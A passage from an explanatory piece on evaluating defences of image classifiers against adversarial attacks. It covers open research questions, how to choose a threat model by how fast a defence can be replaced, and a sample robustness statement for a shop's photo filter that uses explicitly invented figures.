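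- Repeated tests over several years. If PubDef's results lasted as long as those of adversarial training in real use, planning for a weaker attacker would look much safer.
- The price of a break. A company could offer a reward for beating its deployed defence, and record the hours, queries and money that people and AI agents spent. Only three of the 88 research papers that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed gave any cost in dollars.

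Until that evidence exists, the choice should depend on how quickly the defender can replace the defence. The shop can change its cleaner within days, so it can reasonably plan for the sellers it has now and watch for more capable ones. A phone maker or chip designer has to use the same model for years and can't stop attackers from getting it, so it should plan for an attacker who has the weights.

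### A model robustness statement

A short statement can give readers both results and their limits. For the shop, it might read as follows, with invented figures:

> We tested our photo filter, including its cleaner, on 100 banned-product photos that it catches when unaltered, using the vendor's model as of 1 December 2026. The attacker knew how the cleaner works, saw the model's scores, could send 10,000 queries per photo and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. For 22 photos (95% confidence interval: 15–31%), at least one of our score-based, label-only, transfer and adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 98 when we removed the cleaner. On a public stand-in model, an attacker with the weights got 80 of the 100 photos through, so we expect much weaker protection if the vendor's weights leak. We did not test larger changes, products photographed from new angles, or attackers with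 more queries. We will repeat the tests when the vendor updates the model, when someone publishes a better attack on this type of cleaner, or by 1 June 2027, whichever comes first.
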